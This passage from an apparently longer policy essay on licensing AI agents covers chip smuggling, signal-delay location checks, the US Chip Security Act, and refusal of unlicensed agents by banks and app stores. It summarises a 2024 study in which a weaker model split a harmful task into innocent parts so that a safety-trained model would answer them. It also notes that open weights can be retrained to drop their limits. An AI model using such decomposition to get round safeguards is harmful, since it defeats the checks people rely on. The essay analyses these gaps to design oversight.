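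CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each was about as powerful as an H100, that was around 3 percent of the world's stock at the time. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden and sellers have little reason to look for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

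Expiring licenses would make smuggling less attractive, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out. But they would also raise the price of older chips that need no license, and give smugglers a reason to deal in those.

Chips from makers outside the scheme are a harder problem. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which was few by world standards but enough to run a great many agents. One countermeasure is to restrict chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a US bill that Faisal describes, would limit the sale and servicing of machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Such limits can slow a rival's production for some years, but only an agreement with the rival would put rules on the chips it still makes.

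### Checking location by signal delay

A regulator that wants to find smuggled chips can make use of the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
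4. If the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2, or 150*t*, kilometers away.

For example, if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

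Location checks sometimes fail for chips that are where they are supposed to be. Light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and cables rarely run straight. If a chip is 1,000 kilometers from the server along 1,500 kilometers of cable, and takes a millisecond to sign, the round trip lasts 16 milliseconds. That delay shows only that the chip is within 2,400 kilometers of the server, which no longer rules out China. More servers help, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. Near a border even this may not be enough. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from China, so to rule out China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 0.87 milliseconds, and signing alone could take longer.

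Inspectors also can't tell from the bound who is using the chip or what it is running. The bound holds only at the moment of the test, and it depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a computer beside the landmark server and ship the chip anywhere. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, or it may be broken. At the failure rate given earlier for Meta's accelerators, a group of 1,000 has a failure about every two days. But if several hundred chips stopped replying in one week, inspectors would have a good reason to visit.

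The method is not difficult to build. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a prototype for the H100 that a small team of generalist engineers built in a few weeks from existing software. The prototype shows that the timing and the signature work when the machine's owner cooperates, but it doesn't test how well the key would resist attack by an owner who wanted to cheat.

### The Chip Security Act

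The US Congress is close to requiring a check of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025, and eight members of the House introduced their version a week later (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). In its original form, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It also called for a study of stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips function. That study was closer to value constraints than anything in the later versions.

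By July 2025 a redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had extended the deadline to a year. It also added a clause that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch, meaning a way to turn a chip off remotely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. In June its sponsor offered it as an addition to the annual defense bill. This version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has these main provisions:

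- Within a year, exported AI chips for data centers must have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them to a country of concern.
- The mechanism may be a periodic audit, an attestation by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, a signal-delay check, or something else that the department accepts.
- The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to.
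- The department must study how much it would cost to defeat stronger mechanisms on a large scale.
- The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States or to chips for devices outside data centers.

Audits are the weakest of these options. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors while the real ones went to China. Later that month, the bill's lead sponsors cited the concealment methods in past cases when they urged the Commerce Department to start on some of its provisions before Congress acted. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" (Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026)). The budget is also small: the Congressional Budget Office (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026) expects the work to need ten more full-time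 employees and $12 million through 2031, mostly for writing rules, processing licenses and identifying unlicensed exporters.

The chip industry objected to the bill on engineering and trade grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Trade groups had asked in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that the groups want proof at global scale before anyone is allowed to deploy the method, and that such proof is impossible to get without deploying it.

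Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, describes the industry's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not neutral, since he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own conduct makes his account believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt this software, which can track processors for US government audits.

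The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The Chip Security Act is in the House's final version, and as of December 9 Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The Act would be the first US law to require checks on where AI chips are after export, and a licensing body could use the same landmark servers and records. But the Act would do nothing about the two invented agents. The care robot's gate is not a data-center chip, and the purchasing agent could run in Ohio, where the Act doesn't apply, or in an approved data center abroad, where its chips would pass every check.

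### Whether buyers would accept such chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning and argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to use. He accepted software features that an owner chooses to turn on, such as those for finding or wiping a lost phone.

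Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as a single problem, because it could lose foreign customers' trust over either. Technically they are quite different, since a chip's response to a landmark server reveals its approximate location but can't be used to turn the chip off. An operating license is much closer to what Reber rejected, because a chip that needs one stops working if the licensing body refuses to renew the license.

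The dispute is only moderate evidence about what buyers would accept. China's government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise the alarm whatever it believed. Smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips, and some will pay extra for them. But Nvidia denied having any remote control over those chips. Buyers might feel differently about a chip whose maker advertised such control, especially if a foreign government held the keys. China already protested in July against the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

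Nvidia's new location-tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds will provide better evidence. If they accept it without moving to other suppliers, distrust of tracking is less of an obstacle than the industry feared. They might still reject a chip that can disable itself.

### Rented computing, published weights and small models

People can also get around US export rules without moving hardware, because the rules restrict the sale of advanced chips more than their remote use. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, covers a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The AI Overwatch Act, another export bill in the defense package, also targets Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

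It hardly matters where an agent's chips are. A purchasing agent on a rented server in a country without licensing can email a supplier in any other country. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and report very large jobs, which would catch a big training run more often than a single agent. Someone could still divide a big job among many accounts, so the companies would need to compare records, which would reasonably worry customers with trade secrets.

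Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, don't even require an account. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Anyone can copy the weights and retrain the model to ignore its original limits. A regulator therefore has to act before publication, when it can require tests that include such retraining. If the model fails, the developer can keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, a license on new chips can only limit where the model runs and what other systems will accept from it.

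Training or running a model of a given capability also takes fewer chips each year. In August 2025 Epoch found that a single high-end gaming card could run open models about as capable as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A 2024 study by Epoch researchers and others estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months and 10²³ in about six and a half years. A hundred H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about a month.

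A regulator with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss increasingly capable models. Lowering the threshold would soon subject universities and small firms to regulation. Past gains may not continue at this rate, and some may appear only in large models, but the trend is clear enough to conclude that limits on computing mainly provide extra time. A licensing body could use that time to prepare banks and hospitals for unlicensed agents.

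Finally, a person can split a task between a licensed agent and an unlicensed one. In 2024, Erik Jones and colleagues showed how this could work by combining a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that didn't. The weaker model broke the task into innocent-looking parts and passed the difficult ones to the capable model, which answered them without breaking its rules. In one test, which asked for insecure computer code, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3 percent.

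An unlicensed model could similarly invent a supplier and write emails from it, so that the licensed purchasing agent places what looks like an ordinary order. A second model that reads each message separately would probably miss this. The payment gate would still block payment to a supplier that isn't on the signed list. But it can't detect a fake supplier that is on the list, so someone has to investigate suppliers before adding them.

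### Refusing agents at banks, app stores, networks and roads

These routes all leave the agent needing something from the outside world, such as money or access to a road. Institutions that control these things could require an attestation from a licensed chip first. The bank in the earlier example already ignores payments without the gate's signature. A legal duty would extend that to every payment an agent makes:

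1. The agent proposes a payment, and the bank replies with a random number.
2. The gate signs the payment and the number together, and attaches its attestation.
3. The bank checks the signature, the license's expiry date and the list of approved designs.
4. If any check fails, the bank holds the payment until a person at the company confirms it.

The table compares four places for such a duty.

| Who refuses | What they can refuse | Main gap |
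|---|---|---|
| Banks | Payments by unlicensed agents | The agent logs in as a person |
| App stores | Agent programs for phones and computers | People install software from elsewhere |
| Network operators | Connections from unlicensed chips | Encrypted traffic from an agent and a person looks alike |
| Road authorities | Registration of self-driving vehicles and delivery robots | Most agents never use a road |

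Road authorities have the easiest job because a vehicle is visible, has a number plate, and already needs approval in most countries. A city could refuse to register a delivery robot without a licensed gate and remove any robot without a plate. Banks are best placed to stop an unlicensed purchasing agent, since they already check identities and keep running totals. They would have to assume that some agents will use a person's password, and so ask for confirmation on a separate device when a payment is large or unusual. A dishonest employee could still confirm the payment, but would then be personally responsible for it.

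Network operators are a poor choice for enforcing licensing because they can't single out agents, so they would have to demand an attestation from every device, including old laptops and medical equipment. Foster's next bill would more narrowly require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would be verified before the chip could connect. That might work for data centers, which have few owners and known addresses, but it wouldn't work for a gaming card at home.

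None of the four would do much to keep an unlicensed care robot out of use. A family that buys one can use it indoors for years without involving a road authority. A pharmacy could refuse to release medicine to it, and an insurer or home-care service could refuse to work with it. These refusals would discourage a care company more than a family that mainly wants help with lifting.

Every refusal also depends on the attestation being genuine. Attacks like TEE.fail can forge attestations, so a bank should treat an attestation as one piece of evidence and keep its ordinary fraud checks.

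Payment companies have already built a simpler version. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol in which approved shopping agents sign their requests, so merchants can distinguish them from other automated traffic. The signature identifies the agent and whoever vouches for it, but provides no evidence about the agent's hardware. Adding a license to a system like this would be much quicker than starting a new one.

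### Privacy and small developers

If the care robot signs every attestation with the same key, then its pharmacy, its bank and the shop that delivers groceries can combine their records of the man's life. Cryptographers have a partial solution, called direct anonymous attestation, which some computer security chips already support. In simplified form, the chip computes a separate pseudonym for each service:

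*N* = *h*ˣ mod *p*

Here *x* is the chip's secret, *p* is a large public prime, and *h* is a number the chip derives from the service's name. The chip also proves, without revealing *x*, that the secret belongs to some licensed chip. The pharmacy gets the same *N* on every visit, so it can notice a robot that collects too much medicine. The bank gets a different *N* and can't match it to the pharmacy's. The services could still compare names or delivery addresses, so the law would have to limit that separately.

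Anonymity makes cheating harder to detect. If a thief extracts one chip's secret and uses it in 1,000 unlicensed robots, a pharmacy that serves many of them would notice the repeated pseudonym, but no pharmacy would notice if each served only one. If the licensing body obtains the secret, it can block it. Otherwise, the pharmacies would need to compare records, and the man would again lose part of his privacy. For data centers, where the device belongs to a company, it seems reasonable to give up anonymity and use an identifiable key.

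Small developers have more to fear from being refused by banks and app stores than from the license itself, because an agent that these services reject is almost useless, however well it works. Phones provide a precedent, since many Android apps use a Google service to check whether the phone runs approved software. GrapheneOS, a version of Android made for security and privacy, fails the stricter checks because Google hasn't certified it, and some banking apps won't run on it. In 2023 Google engineers proposed letting websites run a similar check by requesting an attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Critics, including the maker of Firefox, objected that this would favor established companies, and Google dropped the plan that November.

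A licensing body can reduce this harm by approving gates that any developer can buy. A start-up would then put a licensed payment gate between its agent and the bank, and would not need a separate examination for a rule about amounts and payees. It would still have to pay for tests of the agent's less exact rules, such as the rule against misleading suppliers.

Banks could also accept unlicensed agents below a spending limit, so that students and hobbyists can experiment. Like the purchasing agent's daily total, this limit has to apply to the combined spending of all an account holder's agents.
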